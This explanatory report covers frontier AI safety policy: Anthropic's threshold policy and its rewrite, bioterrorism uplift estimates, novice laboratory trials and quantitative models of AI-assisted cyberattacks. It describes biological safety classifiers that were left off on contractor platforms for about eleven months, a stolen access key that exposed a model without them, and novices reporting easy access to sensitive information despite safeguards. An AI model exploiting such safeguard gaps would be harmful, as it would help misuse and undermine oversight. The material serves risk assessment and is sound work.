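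OpenAI has made similar decisions. It rated ChatGPT Agent High in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, High in cybersecurity in February 2026, both as precautions, without finding that either model had definitely reached the threshold. The company later slowed the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out a still higher level of cyber capability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

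Precaution was practical for Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent because both companies ran the models on their own servers. They could sell the models with classifiers and remove these later if the danger turned out to be small. OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss, so a precautionary High rating would have been a reason not to release it. The same doubt about a model's abilities can therefore justify different decisions, depending on which safeguards are available.

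### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, the company could present the evidence to governments and competitors and urge them to act too. Anthropic (2026) reported that this had mostly not worked in the first two and a half years. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company remained unsure whether they had passed it.

Anthropic called this position a "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as the example. Its models now passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

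Anthropic did not have to resolve the question to decide on its own safeguards. It applied Level 3 and continued to sell its models. Persuading others was harder, because "we cannot rule it out" is a weak argument for making a competitor spend money or for passing a law. A rule-out standard also becomes less informative over time. Once every new model passes the easy tests, the standard requires safeguards for all of them without distinguishing which are more dangerous.

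The same uncertainty has since extended to more skilled users. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers attempts to misuse its models from December 2025 to August 2026. The Western Journal's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes passages in which the company says Opus 4 was well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The company says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models. The statement about Opus 4 does not settle the May 2025 question, which was about novices, who need help with much simpler steps.

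### From fixed thresholds to reports on overall risk

The ambiguity would have been a bigger problem at the next level. Anthropic said it had introduced Level 3 at reasonable cost, but its policy called for defences against state attackers at higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the strictest standard of security "currently not possible". If no adequate safeguard exists, a standard that requires ruling out the risk can require a company to stop developing or selling a model that is probably harmless.

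In the earlier example, safeguards that cost 20 million a year were worth having at any probability of danger above 2%. If the only adequate response is a pause that costs 500 million, the break-even probability rises to 50%, so an 18% chance of danger would justify the safeguards but not the pause. This assumes the harm at stake stays the same. A more capable model could do more harm, which would lower the break-even probability.

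Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Version 3 separates the commitments Anthropic will keep regardless of what its competitors do from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to maintain the Level 3 safeguards. For more advanced abilities, the new version mostly replaces fixed lists of safeguards with a recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Developers still bear the burden of proof, but Anthropic no longer commits to meeting it in every case if others don't.

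Two kinds of public document partly replace the old promises. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets nonbinding goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress toward them. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, the company assesses the danger that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also describe its competitors' models and its own efforts to bring about regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the report must be approved by Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body.

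In Version 3, Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. If it has a model that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make the strong argument. It will also wait if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are weaker.

The main defence is that safety depends on what all developers do. If one company stops and the others continue, the least careful may take the lead, and the company that stopped loses its chance to do research on the best models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by GovAI, summarizes a fuller defence that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave in a blog post. He stressed how much work Level 3 had taken, doubted that the highest standards of security were achievable, and thought sufficient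 regulation unlikely. He also acknowledged that giving up the implied promise to pause was the biggest change.

The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to conclude that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause. This is a serious problem for any rule-out standard, since the developer that must prove safety usually also designs the tests, interprets the results and decides when the proof is good enough.

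Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later viewed it more favourably. They thought it better for a company to admit that it won't keep a promise than to leave the promise in place, and they valued the new reports, particularly for covering models that Anthropic uses only internally. They still thought the company was now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risk. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger, but a report that admits high risk and still defends deployment would not have the same effect. They also warned that Anthropic would mostly be assessing itself, and that other companies might copy the weaker promises without the added openness.

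Some of these criticisms are weaker than they first appear, because the old policy already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. But many people had understood the promise to pause as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them, which makes its new promises less believable too.

Later changes to the thresholds have added to this doubt. The threshold for new chemical and biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" well-resourced groups develop them. In May 2026 Anthropic narrowed it to models that can substitute for the scarce human experts such a project would need, saying this better matched the danger it had in mind. By August Anthropic thought its models might give such groups significant help but did not meet the new definition, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters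 off* (2026).

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) expects companies to adjust a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act when a model seems dangerous without technically crossing one, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions. But he objects that a threshold is meant to bind a company when it has reasons to make an exception. A company may learn that it drew a threshold badly, but the case for moving it is much more convincing before a model comes close to it.

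### Classifiers that were switched off

If a developer cannot show that its model lacks a dangerous ability, its argument for safety depends on its safeguards. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) revealed that the most important of these, the biological classifiers, had been off on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. They were off from May 2025, when Opus 4 launched, until April 2026. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

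A software flag intended for internal use had switched off the blocking. It also kept the traffic out of the logs used for review, so finding a problem meant going back to the original transcripts. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, and many of these firms could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Level 3 was supposed to stop. Anthropic thought such an attacker could probably have been hired as a red-teamer, someone paid to try to provoke harmful answers.

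The company then had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

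This is reassuring about the 62, but less so about the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If the 30 came from that group, finding no misuse in them is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 35 cases among the 378. There is no particular reason to expect that many. But Anthropic thought an attacker could have used a red-teaming job as cover, so misuse would have been hardest to recognize in these transcripts. The review also depended on Sonnet 5 flagging the right conversations.

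The gap shows how a strong safeguard can give weak protection overall. Suppose that classifiers stop 99% of dangerous attempts wherever they run, but that 5% of attempts come through a channel where they are off. The share that gets past them is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.95%,

about six times the 1% that tests of the classifiers would suggest. If attackers know about the open channel, the share could be far higher. Paying people to break the classifiers on the public product cannot reveal this kind of failure, because the classifiers there are working. Finding it requires an inventory of every route to the model and a check that the safeguards are running on each.

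Anthropic's choice of Level 3 in May 2025 still looks right, since leaving the public product without classifiers would have been worse. But its later assessments were too confident. The company published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap was still open, and left the contractor platforms out of the analysis. It has since changed that report's rating of the risk from very low to low, and says the discovery makes it more likely that similar failures remain unknown. A second failure had already come to light in April 2026, when a few contractors used a stolen access key to reach several models. One of them, the more capable Mythos Preview, was exposed for about two weeks without biological classifiers.

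## How much AI adds to the risk of bioterrorism

Anthropic was able to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 without estimating how likely a biological attack was. But anyone who wants to know how much harm such safeguards prevent, or whether a costlier measure would be worthwhile, needs that estimate. No terrorist is known to have caused an epidemic, so researchers cannot calculate a rate from past cases, the way they can for car crashes. Instead, they have combined records of related crimes, experiments with novices and the opinions of experts.

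### Which past attacks to count

The best-known attempts at biological terrorism involved agents that don't cause epidemics. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo repeatedly failed to make biological weapons and turned to the nerve agent sarin. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax in the United States, and the suspect was a scientist who studied the disease. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites a database of 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of the 130 attempts that involved biological agents, 26 (20%) succeeded. An older count of 14 terrorist cases from the twentieth century gives a success rate of 57%. Both figures may be too high, because failed attempts are harder to detect.

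A reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate a base rate. The narrowest class here, epidemics that terrorists deliberately caused, is empty. By the rule of three, thirty years without such an epidemic rules out only rates above about 10% a year. The chance of thirty such years would be 96% if the true risk were 0.15% a year and 74% if it were 1% a year, so the record barely helps tell the two rates apart.

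Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, compared several ways of estimating how often people would try to make an epidemic weapon. Wider classes contain more cases, but those cases are less like an engineered epidemic. "STEM graduates" here means people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

| Source of the estimate | Attempts per million people a year |
|---|---|
| STEM graduates who sought biological weapons and might have chosen an epidemic agent | about 0.01 |
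| Comparison with plots to kill American presidents | about 0.1 |
| People whose beliefs might motivate such an attack, and how often extremists turn violent | at least 0.00002 to 0.01 |
| Survey of experts and forecasters, for STEM graduates | at most 0.01 to 100 |

Even the first row depends heavily on judgement. The database contains 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and about half of these people seem to have had a STEM degree. Righetti assumes that only about two would have switched to an epidemic agent if they could. Counting all the STEM graduates would roughly triple the rate.

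Public records also miss attempts. The United States has had about eight publicly known incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years, but some experts told Righetti that the true number was above ten a year. He chose a rate of 0.03 per million for STEM graduates, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. If he had chosen 0.01 or 0.1 and changed the rates for other groups in proportion, his final risk estimate would be about a third or three times as large.

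### Righetti's model

The model covers attackers who act alone or in groups of up to five, and epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people. It leaves out states, larger terrorist groups and diseases that don't spread. Righetti multiplies six quantities:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D.

A is the number of people with a given education and enough money to try. L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, and O is the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles outside it, such as police detection. R is the yearly rate at which such people would try. He puts E, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, at 20%, and D, the number of deaths if it does, at 2.5 million.

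He then asks what would happen if AI enabled another 10% of STEM graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them write attack plans that a panel of experts judged satisfactory. The table shows his central inputs, with arrows where the scenario changes them. The last row is the product of the rows above it.

| Input | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means to try (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
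| Could succeed in a laboratory (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Would also succeed outside it (O) | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people a year (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance of an attack each year | 0.59% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.03% → 1.0% |

The last row adds up to 0.77% a year before the change and 5.6% after it. Multiplying by the 20% chance of an epidemic gives 0.15% and 1.1%, which agrees with Righetti's simulated results of 0.15% a year (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.05% (0.15% to 13%). The number of people able to carry out an attack rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people are in groups less likely to try.

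Much of the increase comes from assumptions other than the 10-point rise in STEM graduates' success rate. Righetti also assumes that AI doubles the success rate of biology PhDs, makes people without a STEM degree far more capable, and encourages more people to try. If only the STEM graduates' rate changes, from 1% to 11%, the same calculation gives a risk of about 0.47% a year, which is three times the starting level rather than seven times. The other assumptions are plausible, but a trial that confirmed the 10-point rise would not confirm them.

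The estimate of deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. These death figures are medians, but an expected-value calculation uses the average, which is larger because a few simulated epidemics kill very large numbers of people. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, as products of uncertain quantities often do, the average is about four times the median. The $100 billion therefore probably understates the expected harm implied by his inputs.

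Righetti attributes the wide range of results mainly to uncertainty about how often biology PhDs would attempt an attack and how deadly the worst epidemics would be, both of which are hard to study. PhDs account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk even though there are only 150,000 of them. The estimated chance that a release becomes an epidemic is based largely on private conversations with experts, so outsiders cannot check it.

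Success in the laboratory and success outside it may also be correlated, since someone persistent enough to succeed at one is probably better at the other. Righetti writes that he raised O to 50% for this reason, but his detailed tables use 26% for everyone except PhDs. With O at 50%, the risk in the AI scenario would be almost 2% a year.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the work and gave their own figures. Their medians rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and the summary on GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* page gives the same figures. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the reviewers had seen Righetti's estimates and may have stayed close to them.

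### A trial with 153 novices

Righetti's scenario depends on how much AI helps people succeed in a laboratory, which researchers can measure directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public attempt to do so. Righetti was one of the senior researchers on the trial, so it is not fully independent of the scenario.

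The team recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to language models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training but no instructions on method. The models included Claude Opus 4, and the developers' safety classifiers were off, so the trial measured how much the models might help people if safeguards failed.

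Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence, compared with five people without the models (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with the models making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

People with language models did somewhat better on individual tasks. When growing cells, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored. After seeing the low success rates, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 (according to the statistical model, the true value has a 95% probability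 of being in this range). Using the same statistical model, they estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence.

These results do not show that the models were safe. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and the actual rates were far lower. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that researchers should not treat "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. They recommend deciding beforehand what increase would be dangerous, then testing whether the results exclude it. Their example of a dangerous increase is fivefold. Hong and colleagues' upper limit of 2.62 would exclude that, but not a twofold increase.

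The trial provides some evidence against Righetti's scenario for the models it tested. Calculated from the numbers of successes, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better, so a rise of 10 points is unlikely on these tasks. In his scenario, however, people have three months instead of eight weeks and must complete the whole process. The extra time could let slower participants finish, but having to combine the separate tasks would make success harder.

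The trial does not show danger either. The 1.42 estimate came from an analysis the team had not planned in advance, and its interval is consistent with no effect. The participants also didn't have to buy equipment, set up a laboratory or hide what they were doing. Someone who gets further through the steps may be more likely to succeed eventually, but may still get stuck later.

The models were out of date by the time the results came out in February 2026. GPT-5 became available to participants only in August 2025, and Opus 4.1 only in the final week. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems for biology that make fewer errors, and novices may also have become better at using AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting the effect of new models from their test scores and using slow human trials only for spot checks. That would work only if test scores predicted success in the laboratory,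 and Hong and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that they do.

In another study from the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with AI did better than experts without it. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

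That study had only 57 participants, and ten of them did all the written and multiple-choice work. It used mid-2025 models, and few participants tried Opus 4. But the effect is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The study is a good measure of how much AI helps people find answers, which is only part of L in Righetti's model. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, although this was self-reported and not a test of the safeguards.

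### What experts expected

Experts have also estimated the risk directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. It used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities where data are lacking. The experts' median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they were asked to suppose that language models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

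That second figure is a conditional forecast. The experts expected a fivefold higher risk if models had these abilities, which doesn't imply that they thought models had them. But test results improved faster than most forecasters expected. Zhang and colleagues report that the leading reasoning model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a troubleshooting test, close to the performance the experts had been asked to imagine.

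Forecasters made the opposite error about laboratory work, overestimating how much language models would help. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' trial. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without language models and 27% with them. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, while virologists predicted 30% and 40%. The groups were too small to establish that superforecasters are generally better at this, but the virologists made a large error despite their expertise.

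Learning the results changed people's forecasts only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change is reasonable because the trial was inconclusive and tested only one part of the danger. The forecasts also include accidental releases from laboratories, which AI help for terrorists would not affect, so they cannot be compared directly with Righetti's figures.

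Parry and colleagues also asked people to suppose that a new trial had found 25% success with AI and 5% without it. The median forecast of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. In Righetti's model, a fivefold rise in the success rate of STEM graduates alone nearly doubles the risk, from 0.15% to 0.28%. In both cases, risk rises by a much smaller factor than novices' success rate, but the two results are not fully independent, because Righetti used FRI's earlier survey as evidence.

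The effect of safeguards also depends on which step they act on. According to Righetti, the median expert in the FRI survey thought that only about 10% of STEM graduates could obtain the genetic material for a dangerous virus even if suppliers did not have to screen orders. Mandatory screening would lower that share further. Because the risk model multiplies its inputs, a safeguard that stopped four in five people who could otherwise carry out an attack would cut the 1.1% risk in the AI scenario to about 0.2%, close to the starting level. A safeguard on one company's AI model would achieve much less if attackers could use another company's.

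### Objections and replies

Some researchers consider the subject too speculative to support strong claims. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the existing research and found most studies to be early, speculative or limited in their methods. Two years later, there is better evidence on how much AI helps novices, but no direct evidence on how much it helps attackers.

A common objection is that laboratory work requires tacit skills, which people learn by practice, not from text. Hong and colleagues' trial partly supports this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the people who used language models most did no better at growing cells. But experts had expected growing cells to be hard because of tacit skills, and more than half the participants managed it without AI. The models often gave wrong information about assembling DNA, a task with a much lower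 success rate. Better models could correct such errors without teaching anyone manual skills. AI may need to save people time as well as teach them. Righetti estimates that only 8% of would-be attackers who put in a month of work would continue for a year, and FRI's forecasts imply that most STEM graduates who succeed would need at least that long.

A second objection is that almost nobody wants to cause an epidemic. Most terrorists want attention or political change, and a disease could kill their own supporters. Righetti accounts for this in R, but his rates may still be too high. He derived them largely from whole populations. If those rates applied to everyone in his three groups, capable or not, two or three people a year would begin such a project, or about 80 in thirty years. Yet he counts only about two comparable cases among STEM graduates. Unreported attempts, as with ricin, could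 explain some of the difference, but there would have to be a great many of them.

The main objection to relying on the number of past attempts is that people who consider a weapon impossible to make have little reason to try, so attempts could become more common as AI makes success more likely. Righetti allows for this by doubling R for STEM graduates, but no data support that particular figure. Lone attackers may also care less than organized groups about harming people on their own side.

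The objection that Righetti is merely multiplying guesses is harder to answer. Suppose each of six inputs could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel and the product is usually within a factor of about 15 of the truth, but it is wrong by a factor of 729 if every error goes the same way. Righetti's intervals are wide, but they come from his own judgement of how wrong each input might be. FRI's forecasts varied even more. Before the forecasters saw the trial results, the middle half of their forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

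Without a model, however, people still have to guess, and they don't have to show their guesses. A critic of a model can replace R with a lower number and see what changes. The comparison between the two scenarios is also more reliable than either estimate alone. If Righetti has overestimated the deaths from an epidemic tenfold, both totals are ten times too high, but the sevenfold increase remains. More detailed models, such as those for AI-assisted cyberattacks, break the process into more steps, but each step needs an estimate.

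The Claude Opus 4 example used invented costs of $20 million a year for safeguards and $500 million for a pause. By Righetti's figures, a 10% chance that a model gives attackers the help in his scenario means an expected harm of $10 billion a year, which would justify either measure. If that estimate is a hundred times too high, safeguards that prevent half the harm are still worthwhile, but the pause is not.

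## Modelling AI-assisted cyberattacks step by step

Righetti's bioterrorism model multiplied six quantities and treated success in the laboratory as one of them. Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks are more detailed, splitting an attack into as many as 14 steps and estimating how much AI helps with each. Researchers also have more data on cyberattacks, because criminals frequently use them to extort companies, and police forces and security firms publish some of the figures. These models use probabilistic risk assessment, a method from nuclear engineering that estimates the chance of a rare accident by combining the chances of the smaller events that would lead to it.

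### The reactor study of 1975

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, a study of how likely American reactors were to have a serious accident. Commercial reactors had not run long enough for anyone to measure the accident rate directly, so a team led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen calculated it using two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and traces it back to the pumps, valves, power supplies and human errors that could cause it.

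Suppose, with invented figures, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation and that emergency cooling then fails one time in 100. Multiplying gives one accident in 100,000 years. If the cooling system has two pumps, each of which fails one time in 100, and either pump is enough, both will fail together one time in 10,000. But if both pumps run on the same power supply, and that supply fails one time in 1,000, cooling will fail about 11 times in 10,000, and the power supply will cause about 10 of those failures.

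WASH-1400 estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and its summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with that from meteorites. In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but found that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. In January 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable.

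Lewis's group had nevertheless supported the method, and two months later the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island strengthened the case for it. The accident began with a minor fault, a valve that stuck open, and operators made it worse. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk, while regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks. The report's ranking of dangers had proved useful even though its estimate of the total risk was doubtful, and the commission gradually made such assessments a routine part of regulation.

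In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) examined the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, financial and submarine sectors and found that regulators in all five combine probability estimates with fixed safety requirements. The researchers recommend the same for AI, but note that developers cannot yet offer firm guarantees, because a model's behaviour comes from training and not from a design that engineers can inspect.

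### Splitting an attack into factors

The research organization SaferAI has adapted probabilistic risk assessment to AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the general procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack.

The team described each attack by its attacker, target and method. Standard lists gave 560 combinations, too many to model, so the team chose nine that were realistic, mostly common in the past, and likely to change with AI. They range from invoice fraud against a company by an amateur to theft of weapon designs by a national spy agency. In two pairs of scenarios, the main difference within each pair is the size of the target, to test whether AI lets attackers take on better-defended victims.

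Each model has the same basic form:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance of success is itself a product, because an attacker has to complete every necessary step. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, and the three steps of their attack succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The expected number of successes is

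1,000 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 30.

If AI raises the second probability to 0.3 and the number of attempts to 1,500, the result is

1,500 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 67.5,

which is 2.25 times as many. Each change alone would have produced 1.5 times as many successes, so moderate improvements in several places can add up to a large one.

SaferAI took its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 aims, and kept only the steps whose failure would stop the attack. The most fully documented model covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals copy a company's data, lock its computers and demand money. Without AI, the team estimated that ten criminal groups of about ten people each make 200 such attempts a year. They are more likely than not to complete most individual steps, but their chance of completing all of them is only 6.4%.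 A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, so the expected loss is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

Ransom makes up only about a fifth of the damage. The team assumed that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000, or $165,000 per successful attack, and that recovery costs another $650,000.

Records of past attacks support these figures only loosely, because criminals do not publish their failures and victims often hide attacks or never notice them. In one industry survey, the average cost of recovery for companies of roughly this size fell from $1.5 million in 2024 to $638,000 in 2025. The team checked its result against the $813 million in ransoms that the analysis firm Chainalysis counted worldwide for 2024. If everyone in this trade earned as much per person as the ten groups, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, which is reasonably close.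 This supports the combination of inputs more than any one of them, since 100 attempts a year with a 12.8% chance of success would bring in the same money.

### From benchmark scores to probabilities

To estimate the effect of AI, SaferAI used two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. Cybench contains hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench contains real software flaws that companies had paid people to report. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts questions such as "If an AI can do every task up to this one, how likely is an attacker who uses it to complete this step?" The answers link test scores to probabilities, so anyone with a new model's scores can look up the estimated risk without consulting the experts again.

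The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked only on the ransomware model for smaller companies. The model had ten uncertain inputs and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates twice. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range.

The procedure tries to reduce several known weaknesses of expert judgement. Experts first do calibration exercises, which typically use questions with known answers. If someone is 90% confident in each of ten ranges, about nine should contain the right answer, and people who manage only five learn to give wider ranges. The experts then answer alone, so that nobody follows the most senior or confident person. Afterwards they compare their reasons in a workshop, where superforecasters question them, and then answer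 again in private.

Experts at the workshop disagreed most about numbers such as how many ransomware groups there would be and how often they would attack, and less about the probabilities of technical steps. Some thought AI would bring in many new groups by making up for a lack of technical skill. Others answered that skill was not the main barrier, because a newcomer also needs a reputation and the trust of established criminals, who may demand a deposit. Experts also disagreed about whether groups would use the time AI saves to attack more often, since more attacks would attract more police attention.

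The way experts' estimates are combined also affects the result. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double both the number of attempts and the chance of success, while another expects no change in either. The first predicts four times as many successful attacks and the second predicts the same number as before, so the average of their predictions is 2.5 times as many. Averaging their answers to each question first would give 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as many. SaferAI instead takes a complete set of answers from one expert at a time, so the final range also reflects their disagreement. It gives every expert equal weight, whereas some procedures give more weight to those who did well on calibration questions.

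The process did not remove all the errors. One expert's estimate for an input with AI was a third of the baseline value without it, perhaps because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Experts whose estimates were far from the group average should also have been less certain, but while some were, others were hardly less certain at all.

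Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice mistakes in the baseline. They secretly falsified three of 12 probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and showed all 12 to one expert, who objected to all three false ones. This is encouraging, but a reviewer who notices only 37% of such errors would have a 5% chance of catching all three.

### Language models as stand-in experts

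Nine models require thousands of estimates, and few people are qualified to make them. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI therefore instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model, to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

Both people and the language model estimated the inputs to the ransomware model, so their estimates can be compared directly. For probabilities, the language model's estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they were as much as 70% lower. These gaps compound when quantities are multiplied, so two estimates that are each 70% lower give a product that is 91% lower. In some cases, the human experts predicted an increase in total risk more than ten times as large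 as the one the language model predicted.

The five simulated specialists agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but they were all the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right. They sometimes predicted less help from a more capable AI than from a weaker one, although the instructions said the more capable one could do everything the weaker one could. In earlier tests, the method distinguished harder puzzles from easier ones, and its estimates changed sensibly with the skill of attackers and the strength of defences. Its estimates closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts, but this doesn't show that they are accurate, because nobody yet knows which estimates are closer to the truth.

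### A distribution of losses

SaferAI combined the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow points to a quantity that depends on the one before it. Arrows lead from the benchmark scores at the top to the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the steps and the damage, and from those to the total loss. Entering a new score changes every estimate that depends on it.

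The team then used Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for every input from its estimated range, calculates the loss, and repeats this many times (100,000 in the ransomware model). The results form a distribution, with common losses in the middle and rare ones at the ends.

Suppose that, in the small example, the number of attempts is equally likely to be 500 or 1,500, and the probability of the second step is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. The four combinations give 7.5, 22.5, 22.5 and 67.5 successes. Their average is still 30, but the highest is nine times the lowest.

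The table gives some of the language model's estimates of the inputs to the ransomware model. The first number in each cell is the most likely value, and the brackets contain the middle 90% of the simulated values. "AI of late 2025" means the best benchmark results the team could find in October 2025, so it does not describe today's models.

| Input | Without AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that can do all the benchmark tasks |
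|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Chance of getting into the network | 60% | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Chance of running malicious software | 50% | 61% (10–92%) | 60% (23–90%) |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 65% | 70% (45–86%) | 71% (46–89%) |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.65 million | $0.70 million ($0.28–1.84 million) | $0.76 million ($0.38–1.53 million) |

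The changes are small compared with the ranges. Better AI raises the most likely number of groups from 12 to 18, but even for the AI of 2025 the range is 4 to 58. The human experts were even less certain about the most capable AI. Their average estimate of total risk was higher than three-quarters of the simulated results, because a minority of very large losses raised the average.

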